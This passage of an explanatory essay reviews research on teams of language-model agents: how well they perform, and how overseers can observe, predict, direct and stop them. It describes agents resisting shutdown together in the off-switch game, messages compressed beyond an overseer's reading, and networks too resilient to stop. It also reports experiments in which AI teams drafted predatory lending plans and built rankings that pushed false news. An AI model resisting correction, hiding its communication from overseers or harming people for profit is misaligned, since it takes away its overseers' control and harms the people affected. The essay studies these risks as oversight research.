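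Kim and colleagues based their categories on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which lists 14 ways a team can fail, in three groups: flaws in the designer's specification, poor coordination between agents, and failures to check the result. A single agent can also have a bad specification or fail to check its work, so only the second group is specific to teams.

### Why a good agent gains less from a team

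Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Some invented numbers show why there should be a threshold of this kind. Suppose a team solves 25% of the tasks that one agent would have failed, but coordination spoils 30% of those it would have solved. If *p* is the single agent's success rate, the team's advantage is

0.25(1 − *p*) − 0.30*p*.

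This is 14 percentage points when *p* is 20%, zero when *p* is about 45%, and −19 points when *p* is 80%. When the single agent is better, a team has fewer failures to correct and more successes that it could turn into failures.

The 45% figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. The formula's main terms for team size are 0.040*L* − 0.236*PL*, where *L* rises with the logarithm of the number of agents and *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The two terms cancel when *P* is about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%.

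The threshold is less secure than Kim and colleagues suggest. They call it their most robust finding because the single agent's success remains a significant predictor after they correct for having only six benchmarks. But that result shows only that teams also do well on tasks where a single agent does well. The evidence for fading gains is the term *PL*, whose *p*-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 under the same correction and is no longer significant by the usual standard. The exact crossing point is also uncertain, because the coefficient of 0.040 is indistinguishable from zero. On the last two benchmarks, however, the threshold gave the right prediction for 94% of 16 model-benchmark combinations.

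Even if the threshold is real, it can't be the whole explanation. On the sixth benchmark, which tests command-line work, single agents solved 34.4% of tasks, almost the same share as in financial analysis. Yet central coordination raised success by 80.8% in financial analysis and lowered it by 19.2% on command-line work. Whether the work divides into largely independent parts seems to matter at least as much as how hard it is, which fits Simon's view.

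The study has since appeared in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

### How far these results reach

When Kim and colleagues tested the regression on results they had held back, it explained 37.3% of the variation in success. A much simpler formula using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so the measurements of messages, overhead and errors added very little.

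The full formula identified the best arrangement for 87% of the held-back configurations, but these came from the same benchmarks as the configurations used to fit it. Kim and colleagues then tried it on three newer models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3.0, in web browsing. It ranked the hybrid arrangement first for all three, but another arrangement did best each time. The best team raised success from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. At least on this task, better models still benefited from collaboration. Newer models have since replaced these three too.

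In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and said that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. The audit checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Both flaws make it harder for a team to show any benefit, because an agent that remembers a solution doesn't need a team, and a faulty test can reject correct solutions from teams and single agents alike. Kim and colleagues also used only 20 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which leaves a typical margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way for each model and arrangement, so the small losses on software in the table could easily be noise.

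### A shared medium instead of a coordinator

Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns rises faster than the number of agents. Their formula gives about 109 turns for a team of eight, 15 times as many as for one agent. They concluded that under a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four would have too little left for reasoning.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, blame the way such teams communicate. If each of *n* agents writes a 500-token message and reads all the others, the team reads 500*n*(*n* − 1) tokens in total, which is 28,000 for 8 agents and about 8 million for 128. With an orchestrator, the sub-agents don't have to read each other's messages, but the orchestrator has to read all their reports. In either case, useful messages become harder to find among the rest.

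Their system, ScaleMAS, has no orchestrator and no direct messages. The agents all receive the same instructions and work at their own pace on the same problem. They share a datastore, which they can use in three ways:

1. An agent can publish a piece of finished work, with a short explanation and references to the earlier messages or documents it relied on. The system rejects a message if a reference doesn't exist or if the explanation doesn't state what each reference contributed.
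2. An agent can search for messages by describing what it needs. It receives only the *k* highest-ranked results, however many messages there are.
3. An agent can open particular messages by their addresses, for example to check what a claim rests on.

The ranking depends partly on citations. A message starts with a weight *s* of zero. Each later message that cites it raises the weight to *s* + α(1 − *s*), and all weights shrink a little at every step, so a message that the group stops using gradually loses its position. The score in a search is

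*s* + (the message's relevance) / (the relevance of the best match),

where relevance measures how well the words match the search. Take α = 0.5 and ignore the shrinking. A message with two citations has a weight of 0.75. If it is 60% as relevant as the best match, it scores 1.35 and outranks an uncited best match, which scores 1. Agents never see the weights or the names of the authors.

With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, going from 1 agent to 16 raised the success rate from 38.1% to 65.3% in web browsing and from 24% to 56% in writing formal mathematical proofs. At about 20 million tokens per task, eight ScaleMAS agents solved 60% of the browsing tasks, while sixteen agents in DeLM, a system in which all agents read one shared text, solved 26%. With the same amount of compute, ScaleMAS also did better than AOrchestra, a system with a coordinator, and than agents that debated or worked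 separately. Larger groups repeated less work, so eight agents took only 5.4 times as many turns as one.

Qi and colleagues tested 128 agents only with the small model and only on two tasks. On the proofs, most of the improvement came by 16 agents, and success levelled off just below 60%. On the other task, finding contradictions between passages of software documentation, success kept rising, to 50.9%. They designed that test to reward combining scattered information, and it does not penalise false reports, which suits a large group.

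More agents also means more attempts, so Qi and colleagues compared three versions of a four-agent team:

| Task | Agents share messages | Each agent sees only its own messages | No datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 55.1% | 46.8% | 38.0% |
| Mathematical proofs | 42.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| Fixing software | 80.0% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Finding contradictions | 10.0% | 6.6% | 8.1% |

Sharing helped on every task, but in web browsing about half of the improvement came from giving each agent a private notebook, which a single agent could also have.

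The matched-compute results compare different kinds of team. Qi and colleagues' main experiments don't include a single agent that works for longer using a team's whole compute budget. The closest comparison is the group of separate agents, which amounts to many attempts by one agent. ScaleMAS outperformed that group with both models, but a single agent that built on its own earlier attempts might have done better than the group.

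### Whether the medium is a centre

The ScaleMAS datastore gathers in one place everything the agents publish, but it doesn't direct them. Each agent chooses what to work on, what to search for and what to believe, so the datastore isn't a centre by the definition used so far.

The system's ranking rule still has a lot of influence, because it picks the handful of messages each agent sees out of thousands. When Qi and colleagues removed the citation weights and ranked messages by relevance alone, the success rate of eight agents fell from 60.0% to 40.8% in web browsing and from 23.1% to 9.7% in finding contradictions. The weights work somewhat like Hayek's prices, because they combine many separate judgements into one number that guides everybody. But the agents can't see the weights, so they can't decide to ignore them as a manager can ignore the price of tin.

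Systems with a coordinator performed much worse when agents dropped out. AOrchestra lost more than half its score when every agent was missing for one step in five on average, because the coordinator was sometimes missing too. ScaleMAS kept working because published messages stay in the datastore after the agents that wrote them leave. But Qi and colleagues removed agents and left the datastore running, much as Gagliardi and Seminara disabled suckers and left the controller intact. If the datastore failed, each agent would again be working alone. A designer could keep copies of the datastore, which is probably easier than keeping a spare orchestrator up to date with the work.

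Citations could also entrench a mistake, much as army ants walking in a circle strengthen the trail they are following. A wrong message that picks up a few early citations will rank higher, so more agents will find it and may cite it. Unlike the ants, agents can check a message's references. So far, citations seem to be a good signal. In web browsing, messages that named a document containing real evidence received about twice as many citations from other agents as messages that named other documents. However, Qi and colleagues' tests with a permanently failing agent did not show how a group handles convincing errors, which are harder to ignore than silence, because that agent published nothing.

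### Coordinated and separate searches for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes another large group with a shared medium, where coordination made less difference. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents work alone, each on an assigned part of the code.

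With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws in 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million. The separate agents found 21 in 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. But the separate agents had been told to look in the core directories, and roughly half of the coordinated agents' finds were outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token. Its rounded figures are consistent with a moderate lead for the coordinated agents, perhaps 5 per million against 3, though 21 finds from the separate agents are too few to establish one.

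So the group's clearest advantage was its freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find. Separate agents could have the same freedom, but they might all search the same places. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working from the same model chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their copy of a project. When agents are this similar, their errors won't reliably cancel out, and the agents need some way to avoid duplicating one another's work. The coordinated agents specialised in different kinds of flaw and built their own tools, and Anthropic predicts that groups of this kind will eventually do better than uncoordinated search.

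Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found. Using both methods would help to find as many flaws as possible.

Searching for flaws is also unusually easy to divide, since an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the other agents' work. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that coordination would help more in a real attack, where many agents can act before the defenders respond and one agent can ask another to look for a particular weakness. The number of tokens used per flaw found wouldn't measure either advantage.

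### When each agent has part of the facts

In a further experiment, Anthropic isolated the harm from dividing information among agents. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. All four had a common set of facts that favoured the worse option, but each also had facts of its own, which together favoured the better one. The agents could talk freely before voting.

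A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups running on other models did so in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected by chance. The weaker groups scored this low because they settled on the option that their shared facts supported, and either never discussed the decisive facts or gave them too little weight once the other members agreed.

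This is good evidence for the central-integration view, at least for models below the level of Mythos 5. In the two-bit game, agents did badly because they couldn't send a message. Here they could send as many as they wanted, but each had to recognise that what it knew was important and then persuade the rest. However, Anthropic's game was deliberately misleading, and the facts in ordinary work will seldom be so misleading. The single agent was also given all the facts, whereas in practice someone would have to collect them.

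In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. She attributes this to poor social intelligence rather than poor coding skill, whereas Yan at Cognition blames the conflicting assumptions that parallel agents make. *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested eight language models in a setting where agents lost almost nothing by helping a teammate and were instructed to do so. More capable models weren't reliably more cooperative. Some models lacked the competence to coordinate, and an explicit protocol roughly doubled their performance. Others could have helped their teammates but didn't, and a small reward for sharing helped.

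These problems may shrink as developers train models to work together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, kept proposing conflicting changes, most of which never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent stuck to its own files. Only with Sonnet 5, the most recent model tested, did agents work on the same files and get most of their changes accepted.

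Anthropic also varied how the groups were organised, but this made little difference. Some groups had only general instructions to cooperate, some had prescribed roles, and some had one agent acting as chief executive and assigning the work. All the games were bad. They had confusing interfaces and ran too fast or too slow for human players. Anthropic thinks the models lacked taste and needed much more direction from people. A chief executive agent would presumably lack taste too if it ran on the same model as the other agents.

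## Arguments on whether a network of sub-agents is easier to control

People need to be able to observe, predict, direct and stop a group of agents whose work could cause harm. Researchers disagree about whether dividing the work among many agents makes this easier, partly because they have different kinds of network in mind.

### Two kinds of network

Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, argues that people should not hand large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, to one powerful AI agent. Drexler is an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. His earlier proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, was a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task. An "open agency" organises such tasks into roles:

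1. People state a goal, and several AI models propose different plans.
2. Other models compare and criticise the plans to help people select one.
3. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule.
4. Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

In an open agency, the goal is given in a prompt and the planner has to write down its plan because another agent will carry it out, whereas a single agent's goal and plan could both stay hidden inside it.

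In *AGIs as collectives*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020) considers a looser network, made up of many copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Each copy could fill any role and might have large-scale goals of its own. Ngo compares this collective with a single AGI that can do the same amount of intellectual work, and leaves open which would be safer.

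Drexler's safeguards come from the roles, not the number of agents. He allows one very capable model to fill every role, and he warns in a footnote that agents built from language models are opaque and may be a poor starting point for safe AI. Most of today's teams consist of language-model agents, so having many members doesn't by itself give them the benefits of an open agency.

Separating roles also takes more hardware. One commenter on Drexler's proposal estimated that repeated cross-checking would require 10 to 20 times as much. Another worried that even well-behaved agents would be under pressure to win larger budgets for their own parts of the project. The first commenter replied that agents would avoid deception because it could be discovered in the logs. That doesn't answer the objection, which concerned the behaviour of the whole system and didn't assume that any agent lies.

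### Observing

Members of a collective have to communicate, and people may be able to read their messages, whereas the modules inside a single AI may develop private ways of exchanging information. *AGIs as collectives* suggests that developers could make a collective easier to understand by limiting how much information its members can send one another.

Donald Hobson objected in the comments that a tight limit could have the opposite effect. Agents that must save space will compress their messages, and well-compressed data looks like random noise to anyone without the key. For example, an agent needs only ten binary digits to tell another which of 1,024 plans to follow, but an overseer who intercepts "1101001110" can't tell which plan it refers to without the list. The Cooperative AI Foundation sees a similar risk in training agents to work together under limits on tokens and turns, which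 rewards brief messages whether or not people can understand them.

Developers could avoid some of this by restricting the form of the messages as well as their length. For his model, for example, Drexler suggests that people reject poorly explained plans. But a clear message still shows only what one agent told another, and the sender's reasons may remain hidden.

A network of agents may also produce more text than people can read. If each of 1,000 agents writes one 500-token message, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 25 hours to read the roughly 375,000 words. In practice, other AI models would have to do most of the monitoring. They would also need to look at several agents together, because someone can divide a harmful job into pieces that each look innocent.

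### Predicting

Ngo thinks a collective would probably pursue goals less single-mindedly than an equally intelligent single AGI, because its members may have different goals. But he also thinks competition between members could instead push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies makes humanity more dangerous to chimpanzees.

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what Ngo meant by "safer". Ngo answered that the main arguments for expecting AGI to be dangerous assume it has properties such as strong goals and a lack of interpretability, so they apply less to a system with less of those properties. Dai replied that AGI could turn out badly in many other ways. He thought that perhaps only a few designs were both feasible and safe, and that some of these might be highly goal-directed.

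Ngo replied that hardly anybody had scrutinised most of Dai's other arguments, and that people who predict an unprecedented danger have the burden of proof. Dai did not think the prediction was so bold, since superhuman AI would be more powerful than anything before it. Ngo had already conceded that making a system less goal-directed might not help until the change passed some threshold. They never settled the matter. A group whose members have conflicting goals could be less dangerous but harder to predict.

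A group can also be inconsistent even when all its members are consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem, the "discursive dilemma", in 2002. In the standard example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable. Under the law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
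|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge applies the law correctly, but the majority's three answers contradict it. List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, treats all the judges equally, and settles each question in the same way, using only the answers to that question.

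The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and deriving the answer to the third, which makes the defendant liable. If it votes only on the third question instead, the defendant is not liable. An observer therefore has to know the court's procedure as well as each judge's views to predict the verdict.

The same could happen to three agents that vote on whether an action is authorised, whether it is harmless, and whether to go ahead. An overseer who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong. If each agent's opinion on each of the first two questions were decided by a coin toss, the contradiction would arise in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%. The figure approaches 25% as the group grows. An orchestrator that collected the answers and worked out the conclusion itself would remove the contradiction, but it would still have to choose between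 the two procedures.

### A thousand agents and one rule

Suppose a network has 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of breaking an important rule during a job. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If they all fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance is only 0.1%, but then all 1,000 break the rule together.

| How the agents fail | Chance of any breach | Typical number of agents involved |
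|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 1 or 2 |
| In ten independent groups of 100 | 1% | 100 |
| All together | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Every row has the same average of one breach per job. Which row is worst depends on how much damage a single breach does. If one agent can ruin everything by publishing a password, independent failures are about 630 times as likely to cause this as perfectly correlated ones. To reduce the risk from independent failures to 1%, developers would have to make each agent about 100 times as reliable.

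But if the overseers can deal with up to ten breaches at once, independent agents will exceed that limit about once in 100 million jobs, and perfectly correlated agents once in 1,000.

Copies of the same model are likely to be closer to the correlated case. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes two ways many agents could start misbehaving together. One agent could influence the others, or they could all encounter the same misleading feature of a shared environment, such as a company's code repository. It recommends running monitors on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different model family, because a monitor of the same kind might fail at the same time.

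This arithmetic is a weak argument for using one agent instead of many, because a single agent doing all the work in sequence would have about as many opportunities to break the rule. But it would be easier to halt after its first breach, before it reached the rest of the work.

### Directing

In a network with separate roles, people can replace a bad planner without retraining the agents that carry out the plans. They can also change how the agents work together. Ngo thinks a collective's structure would be much easier to redesign than that of a single AGI, just as a committee is easier to reorganise than a brain. Hobson doubts the comparison, because many of the obstacles to modifying brains don't apply to AI. Ngo adds that the collective could redesign its own structure to improve the flow of information. This might make it more capable, but its overseers could lose track of how it works.

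Changing the goals of the whole network may be harder. Developers can retrain a single AGI on a new objective the same way they trained it on the old one. In a collective, they have to work out which members deserve credit for a joint result. Ngo gives the example of an agent that starts to learn a useful skill but interferes with the others while practising. The group's reward falls, so the agent learns to stop trying.

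Control theory offers a more precise way to compare networks. It defines controllability more narrowly, as whether inputs can steer a system from any state to any other. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) reviews what this means for networks in which each node's state is a number and each node influences others through one-way links.

In 2011, Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási published a rule for how many independent inputs such a network needs. As *Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics* (2011) states it, the number is

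max(*N* − *M*, 1),

where *N* is the number of nodes and *M* is the size of the largest set of links in which no two links start at the same node or end at the same node.

In a chain of nine nodes, all eight links belong to this set, so the chain needs 9 − 8 = 1 input. A driver does something similar with a car, using the pedals to change its speed and, through the speed, its position. In a network with a hub and eight leaves, every link starts at the hub, so the set can contain only one of them. The network needs 9 − 1 = 8 inputs, one for the hub and one each for seven of the leaves. (If the leaves also send signals back to the hub, the set can contain one link in each direction, and the answer is 7.)

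The hub controls the leaves poorly because they all receive the same signal. If one leaf responds twice as strongly as another and both start at zero, the first leaf's value will always be twice the second's, whatever the hub sends. The octopus's brain may have a similar problem if, as the stimulation experiments suggest, its commands reach several arms at once.

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, object that the count depends on a hidden assumption. By default, a node in the 2011 model keeps its value unless another node or an input changes it. Most real parts also change on their own, as when a neuron's activity returns to its resting level. Mathematically, this acts like a link from the node to itself. If every node has such a self-link, *M* equals *N*, because no two self-links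 share a start or end node. Under the rule, one input is then enough for any network.

A small example shows how one signal can then steer two leaves separately. The hub sends both leaves the same number each hour, and each leaf adds it to its total. Leaf A loses half of its old total before adding the new number, while leaf B keeps everything. To bring A to 1 and B to 3, the hub sends 4 and then −1:

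A = ½ × 4 − 1 = 1 and B = 4 − 1 = 3.

If A lost only 1% of its total each hour, the hub would have to send 200 and then −197 to reach the same result. A small error in either signal could then outweigh the result. Cowan and colleagues accept that controlling a large real network through one input is neither reasonable nor practical. They think finding out whether a system is nearly uncontrollable is more important than counting its inputs.

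Neither count applies directly to an ordinary orchestrator, which can send different instructions to different sub-agents. The hub better models a broadcast, such as a change to an instruction that every agent shares. If the agents are identical copies in identical situations, a broadcast can't make one stop and another continue. But a single signal may be enough for an overseer who wants them all to stop.

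In control theory, the counterpart to controllability is observability, which is whether an observer can work out a system's internal state from its outputs. If eight leaves with no dynamics of their own feed into one hub that adds up their signals, an overseer who sees only the hub can't work out what each leaf contributed. Similarly, an overseer who sees only an orchestrator's summary may not be able to tell which sub-agent made a mistake.

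### Stopping

Turning off an orchestrator doesn't necessarily turn off its sub-agents. One of Nayebi's (2026) requirements for an agent that accepts shutdown is therefore that any sub-agents it creates must obey shutdown commands too. But agents that each accept correction when alone may still resist it as a group.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show how with a mathematical model. It builds on an earlier game for one agent, which can act immediately, wait for a person to approve or reject the action, or switch itself off. If the agent is unsure whether the action is good, it has a reason to wait, since the person may prevent a mistake. But it also expects the person to make mistakes. An action worth *u* gets approval with probability

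e^(*u*/β) / (1 + e^(*u*/β)),

where a higher β means a less reliable person. If the agent's belief about *u* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it prefers to wait as long as |μ| is no more than σ²/(2β). An agent therefore defers when it is uncertain enough and trusts the person enough.

In the version with two agents, each controls one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. Acting means launching the campaign despite the manager's off switch. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the company earns 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a variance of 1 in both cases, and β is 1. The table gives the first agent's expected payoff, followed by the second's:

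| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent prefers to wait, for a payoff of 0.49 rather than 0.48. If both are waiting, the first agent can raise its payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. The second then does better by acting too, which raises its payoff from 0.03 to 0.10. Both acting is the only pair of choices in which neither agent gains by changing its choice alone, but both expect less from it than if they had both waited.

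What changes is the risk of waiting. When the other campaign is certain to run, an agent that waits gives the manager the chance to run only that campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The first agent's decision now depends on how much its campaign adds to the other one:

(0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂) − *u*₂ = 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂).

By its own beliefs, this has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. It would wait only if the mean were at most 0.32/2 = 0.16.

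The result doesn't hold if the total profit is just the sum of the two campaigns' profits. The other campaign then contributes the same amount whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the agent's choice. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this case, any number of agents that each accept correction alone also accept it together. But even a small interaction between the profits can change this. For example, an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 will wait when the limit is 0.5. If acting alongside the other agent adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, the expected value rises to 0.55 and the agent acts.

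The example only works if the manager's judgement is fairly bad. When β is 1, the manager has about a 27% chance of approving a campaign that would lose 1. If β were 0.5, that chance would fall to 12%, and the second agent would prefer to wait even if the first acted, so both acting would no longer be a stable outcome. If the manager never made mistakes, an agent couldn't lose by waiting. Better human judgement, or agents that trust it more, would therefore help.

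The model also assumes that the agents choose at the same time and can't communicate. In another version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two countries' cyber-defence systems. There are two stable outcomes. Either both systems wait for approval and get 6 each, or both act without it and get 3 each. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. A system should act only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act, so a credible promise to wait could keep both under control. In the advertising example, a promise would not be enough, because the first agent would gain by breaking it.

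Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had earlier modelled two agents that can always ask a human for supervision. For a case where one agent has to defend itself against the other, they work out what the defending agent must believe about the game and about human rationality to keep asking. Neither paper shows how often real AI agents reason this way, but both show that testing each agent's willingness to accept correction does not establish that the group will accept it.

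Networks that survive damage can also be harder to stop, for a mechanical reason. If any seven of ten controllers can finish a job, someone trying to stop it by disabling controllers has to disable four. The ScaleMAS teams kept working when agents dropped out, which is useful in an accident but not when a person is removing agents to stop the team. Cutting off something all the agents need, such as their computers or shared datastore, would be quicker if none of them can carry on elsewhere.

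### Whether only the top level matters

Jan Kulveit, who works on the alignment of complex systems, argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that researchers lack a good mathematical theory of agents made of other agents. Game theory describes how separate players cooperate or compete, but it usually treats a coalition as a different kind of object from a player. Kulveit wants a theory that describes a company and its employees in the same terms, with beliefs and goals at both levels. The theory should also represent conflicts between levels, including cases where the whole gains power at the expense of its parts.

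The example of the three judges shows why this could be useful. No judge holds the court's position on the case, so a list of the judges' opinions doesn't describe it. List and Pettit's theorem explains how such a position arises, but it doesn't attribute goals to the court or explain how the court might try to influence its members. A company, for example, may want its employees to be more loyal.

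A commenter replied that the important question is still whether the agents at the top of the hierarchy are aligned, and added that people usually understand economies and nations with several partial tools rather than one overall theory. Kulveit answered that the larger agent isn't necessarily the more powerful one. For example, a university's tea appreciation society is made up of students but has much less power than they do.

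Kulveit's answer is about the whole group, while the commenter may have meant only the orchestrator, the agent that gives the orders. If the orchestrator can see what its sub-agents do and replace any of them, its alignment probably matters most. But an aligned orchestrator could still receive misleading reports, or its sub-agents could act before it can respond. A network without an orchestrator has no top agent to align, so its developers have to rely on the members and the rules that connect them.

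## Experiments and incidents on controlling networks of sub-agents

In Agrawal and colleagues' off-switch game, a mathematical model, agents that each accept correction alone can resist it together. Real agents might behave better or worse. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model that follows its developer's ethical guidelines when it works alone still follows them as part of a team. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used Anthropic's models.

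### AI consultants and programmers

In each of the experiments' 12 tasks, the most profitable solution would harm somebody. In ten tasks, a team of AI consultants wrote a business proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies, for example for discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. The team's managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. A single agent doing the same task received a list of the roles and had to imagine the team's discussion before writing the proposal.

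In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coding agents, which had to get another agent's approval for their work. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible, from a collection in which false articles tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

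Seven language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value, and again for ethics. They based the ethics grades on principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its models should behave. For the programs, the researchers counted views, false articles, costs and missed cases of sepsis.

With Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Some of this difference came from refusals, which earned nearly full marks for ethics and were more common among single agents. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. In one task, which was to increase sales of a painkiller, the remaining single-agent proposals averaged 5.16 on ethics and the teams' proposals averaged 3.42.

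In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from lending. It had noticed that its most profitable customers were often poor or from minority groups, and kept extending their loans. A single agent refused to target them and suggested fairer loans and financial education. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team of agents proposed finding such customers by zip code, encouraging them to refinance, and preparing documents to defend the plan against regulators. The team scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

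The single agent got a low business score partly because the instructions told graders to mark down proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. The teams' business advantage in consulting is therefore less meaningful than their ethical disadvantage. This grading issue doesn't apply to the programming tasks, where the teams also got more views and lower costs.

To check the AI graders, the researchers recruited people online to rate 74 of the proposals. The raters didn't know whether a single agent or a team had written each proposal, and they had to judge the effects of carrying it out, regardless of how cautiously it was worded. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the AI graders gave the same proposals averages of 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was slightly smaller in the human ratings but still large. Only one person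 rated each proposal, so we don't know how much the raters would have disagreed.

### Narrow jobs and ignored objections

The transcripts suggest two reasons for the teams' behaviour. First, dividing a task can leave nobody responsible for keeping it ethical. Consultants with broad roles raised concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting profits, tended to do them without considering the wider effects.

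The same thing happened in one of the news runs. The team's documentation described the aim of limiting misinformation, but a different agent wrote the code that ranked the articles, using the formula

priority = 0.7 × (misinformation score) + 0.3 × (confidence).

If confidence is 0.8, an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 gets a priority of 0.87, while one with a score of 0.1 gets 0.31. The program therefore put the articles most likely to be false at the top, and 88% of its 50 recommendations were false. In the matching run, a single agent wrote a formula that lowered an article's rank if it was likely to be false. With that formula, 20% of recommendations were false, still well above the task's limit of 5%.

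The team's formula looks more like a mistake than a decision to spread misinformation. Shen and colleagues accept that lack of skill can cause some of these ethical failures. The cause matters for the remedy, because a simple test of the finished program would have caught this mistake, but a team that knowingly chose profit over accuracy might ignore the test.

The second reason is that agents that noticed a problem often failed to influence the others. In the consulting teams, colleagues ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and later stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. The communications director then compiled a proposal from the contributions of the agents still taking part. In one of the programming teams, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

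Shen and colleagues say that simple forms of review don't close the gap, because the programming teams already had peer approval and reviewers usually ran the existing tests and approved the work. But they give no figures for teams without review, so review may have narrowed the gap. They leave dedicated monitors for future work. We can therefore learn little from the result about Drexler's open agency, which relies on independent monitors and on people who choose the plan.

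Repeated revision, rather than the division of work, could also explain the difference. The consulting teams developed their proposals over several rounds of emails, while the single agent only imagined such a discussion. A single agent that spent several rounds making its own proposal more profitable might drift from its guidelines too. Testing this would require a single agent that revised its work as many times as the team did, ideally with the same amount of compute.

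### Which models showed the gap

The researchers repeated the experiments with Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety when working as an agent. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

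The gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. In the third, the news task, both improved by about 0.21, so the gap stayed the same. Better training of the individual model can evidently make a team behave better, but how much depends on the task.

The researchers tested three other models. Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model, had a similar gap to Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics with or without a team. GPT-5 Mini had trouble sending emails in the right format, so its teams did worse than single agents on business goals. OpenAI didn't train its models on Anthropic's constitution, so the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's published rules. Single agents then did better than teams on only some tasks.

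Shen and colleagues say that in some realistic tasks a model follows its developer's guidelines when working alone but not in a team, though they add that not all AI organisations are less ethical than single agents. The results are good evidence that such tasks exist, at least for the older Anthropic models. They don't show how common such tasks are, and the researchers chose these ones because profit and ethics conflicted.

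### When agents follow the majority

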